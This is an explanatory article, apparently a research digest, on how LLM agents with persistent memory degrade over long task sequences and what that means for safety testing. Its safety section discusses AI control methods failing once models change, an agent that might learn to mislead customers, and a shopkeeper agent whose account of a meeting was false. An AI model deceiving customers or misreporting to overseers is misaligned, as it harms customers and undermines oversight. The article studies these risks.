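| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.42 |

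The advice made the code much tidier from the start, but in most cases quality still declined from stage to stage. With GPT-5.4, quality improved. The apparent drop in correctness may be partly due to chance, because the baseline figures come from each model's best run.

### When nothing is reset between tasks

Only the files persist in *SlopCodeBench*, but a deployed agent usually keeps much more. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, reports on *No Reset*, a paper by Romain Froger and colleagues that was under review in December. *No Reset* turned two existing benchmarks into sequences of tasks: SWE-bench Pro and GAIA2, which tests personal-assistant work. The conversation, memory, files and results of earlier actions carried over from one task to the next.

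Voss reports that agents that did well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable in these sequences, but doesn't say by how much. By contrast, every system in *Continual Learning Bench* gained from experience on average, though Asawa and colleagues chose tasks in which early items reveal something useful for later ones. If earlier tasks teach an agent little, the record of those tasks mostly takes up space in the context, and any damage the agent did during them remains.

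Froger and colleagues also trained models on whole sequences of tasks, so that an action in one task could affect success in later ones. Voss reports that this made agents more reliable and that the improvement carried over to kinds of task they hadn't trained on. If so, part of the problem is that developers usually train models on separate tasks, and they could fix that before release without learning on the job.

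In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), agents working through a long series of data-analysis requests took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request late in the series than early on. They may have been efficiently reusing earlier work, but the paper suggests that they also checked less, so early errors were more likely to survive.

The researchers then reset the agents' working environment once, partway through. Accuracy on later requests rose on tasks where the agent without a reset had done badly and fell on tasks where it had done well, which is consistent with bad files doing harm and good files helping. Chance could also explain part of this pattern, because the researchers grouped the tasks by how well the agent without a reset did on the same later requests. Some of the worst results would have been bad luck, and would have improved on a second attempt even without a reset. Running the agents a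 second time without a reset would show how much of the effect is real.

### How to tell the failures apart

From outside, several different failures look the same, because in each case an agent with plenty of experience does something it should have known not to do. They need different remedies, though. The tile wholesaler might see any of these:

| Failure | At the wholesaler | What should stop it |
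|---|---|---|
| Repeating a corrected mistake | Staff have said twice that branch orders are in pence, and the agent reports them in pounds again | A reminder at the right moment |
| Holding to a stale belief | The branches have switched to pounds, and the agent still divides by 100 | A corrected note |
| Copying an action whose reason has gone | The agent knows that March's system failure is over, but still copies orders into a spreadsheet every morning as it did then | Removing the old actions from its record |
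| Building on its own poor work | The agent made a faulty report template in April, and every report since has been wrong | A repaired template |

An agent repeats a corrected mistake either because the memory system failed to store or load the correction, or because the agent failed to use a correction that was already in its context. Storing more text won't help in the second case, so the first thing to check is whether the correction was in context when the agent repeated the mistake.

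The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach* describes research on agents that fail to use information they have already seen. Agents noticed a restriction and later broke it while fixing something unrelated, or saw a command fail and soon tried nearly the same one again, sometimes with the relevant information still in the context. Meta added a second agent that keeps a record of facts and past attempts and reviews the latest steps at fixed intervals. It then either sends the working agent a short reminder or sends nothing, because too many reminders would be distracting. The Decoder reports better scores on two benchmarks.

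A stale belief was once true, so a test for one should change the circumstances and keep everything else the same. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time* (2026) does this by giving an agent the same records on two dates, one before a scheduled event and one after it. An agent that gives the same advice on both dates hasn't accounted for the time that has passed. At the wholesaler, an equivalent test would be to ask the agent in June for help preparing for a stock count planned for May. The date in the record would be correct, but the agent would have to work out that it had passed.

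Copying is harder to detect because the agent may hold no false belief. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) tests for it by swapping one model for another partway through a series of related tasks, such as buying six compatible products on a shared budget, and leaving the earlier history in the context. If the new model acts like the old one only when that history is in the context, the habit comes from the history. A firm that upgrades its agent's model might therefore keep some of the previous model's bad habits.

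Testing whether an agent's own poor work is the cause requires separating the effects of its memory from those of its surroundings. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) runs each model twice on 352 tasks, once with its memory and once without, in environments that change 26 times. In both runs, the effects of earlier actions remain in the environment. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) also leaves failed actions unrepaired, so a file the agent deleted by mistake is still missing when a later task needs it.

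Clearing the memory isn't quite enough, however, because the two agents act differently and change their environments in different ways. The wholesaler could instead copy its agent's memory and files at the end of June and run July's tasks from that copy four times, once for each combination of keeping or clearing the memory and keeping or repairing the files. Suppose the agent gets 60% of tasks right with both kept, 62% with only the memory cleared, 85% with only the files repaired, and 84% with both changes. Then nearly all the trouble is in the files, and better notes would achieve almost nothing.

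Real failures can also have more than one cause. When the shopkeeper brought back its discount codes, it may have lost track of the new policy, copied the many earlier conversations in which it had agreed to discounts, or both.

### What changes for safety

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Epoch AI points out that an agent that could learn unfamiliar tasks on the job could also acquire such an ability after the tests. At present the developer makes the last important change to a model and can examine the result, but an agent that learns keeps changing while customers use it. The forum essay *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* calls this the loss of a "last-mover advantage".

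According to the essay, several safeguards will probably weaken. Testers may not be able to realistically imitate months of accumulated memory. Developers sometimes remove dangerous material from a model's training data, but an agent could come across the same material at work. Some methods of AI control, which aim to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to, may fail once the model can change.

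Auditing agents after release would help, but it could be expensive. If a developer checks *n* randomly chosen agents and finds nothing wrong, a standard rule gives the highest rate of dangerous agents that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a developer audited 300 of its customers' 10,000 agents and found no problem, up to 1% of the agents, or 100, could still be dangerous. The result would also start to go out of date as soon as the agents learned something new. If the agents all shared one model and had no memories, a single audit would apply to every copy.

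On-the-job learning could change an agent's aims as well as its abilities. Developers choose training tasks partly to avoid rewarding bad behaviour, but nobody selects a customer's daily work for that purpose. For example, a shopkeeping agent whose weights changed in response to its profits might learn to mislead customers. The essay adds that if many copies share a memory or receive the same weight updates, a harmful lesson could spread from one to the rest. These arguments concern future systems, because the essay describes current agents as very weak continual learners.

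There is already experimental evidence that accumulated experience can make agents worse, mostly at their tasks. For instance, GPT-5.4 solved fewer puzzles after repeatedly rewriting its own notes. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post apparently written by an AI agent, summarises a November paper on puzzles that return later in a new form. When a saved note named the returning puzzle, the agent solved 52% of 46 cases, compared with 81% of 129 cases without such a note. The agent may have written notes on the harder puzzles, so this doesn't prove that the notes did harm. But the same harness also ran code less often with its memory on. At the lowest effort setting, it ran code 2.7 times per puzzle, compared with 15.4 times with memory off.

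Evidence from training bears slightly more directly on safety. After self-distillation on chemistry questions, Qwen2.5-7B became worse at following instructions, and developers usually give an agent some of its safety rules as instructions. But a model that follows fewer formatting rules won't necessarily agree to help with a crime. A direct test would give an agent the same dangerous requests before deployment and every month afterward, with and without its notes. If it refused less often only when it had its notes, the notes would be responsible. If it also refused less often without them, and its weights had changed, training would be the more likely cause.

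Failures are easier to investigate and fix when an agent's weights are fixed. The model that customers use is the one the developer tested, so an investigator can reproduce a failure by loading the same context, and can often remove the cause by deleting a few lines of it. People or other models can also read an agent's notes for signs of trouble, which they can't do with a change to billions of weights. The forum essay therefore suggests that agents should keep safety-critical updates in text, but adds that agents limited to text might lose out commercially to those that aren't. Notes can also be false in ways that reading them won't reveal. The shopkeeper's account of its meeting with the security team was false, but a reader would have had to ask the team to find that out.

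An agent's behavior and abilities can also change while its weights stay fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, solved far more Brainfuck problems with the same weights once it had a small library of helper code. Files that an agent collects or writes after release could extend a dangerous ability in the same way. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, treats memories, task lists and permissions as part of the working system. A test of the model alone would leave all of these out.
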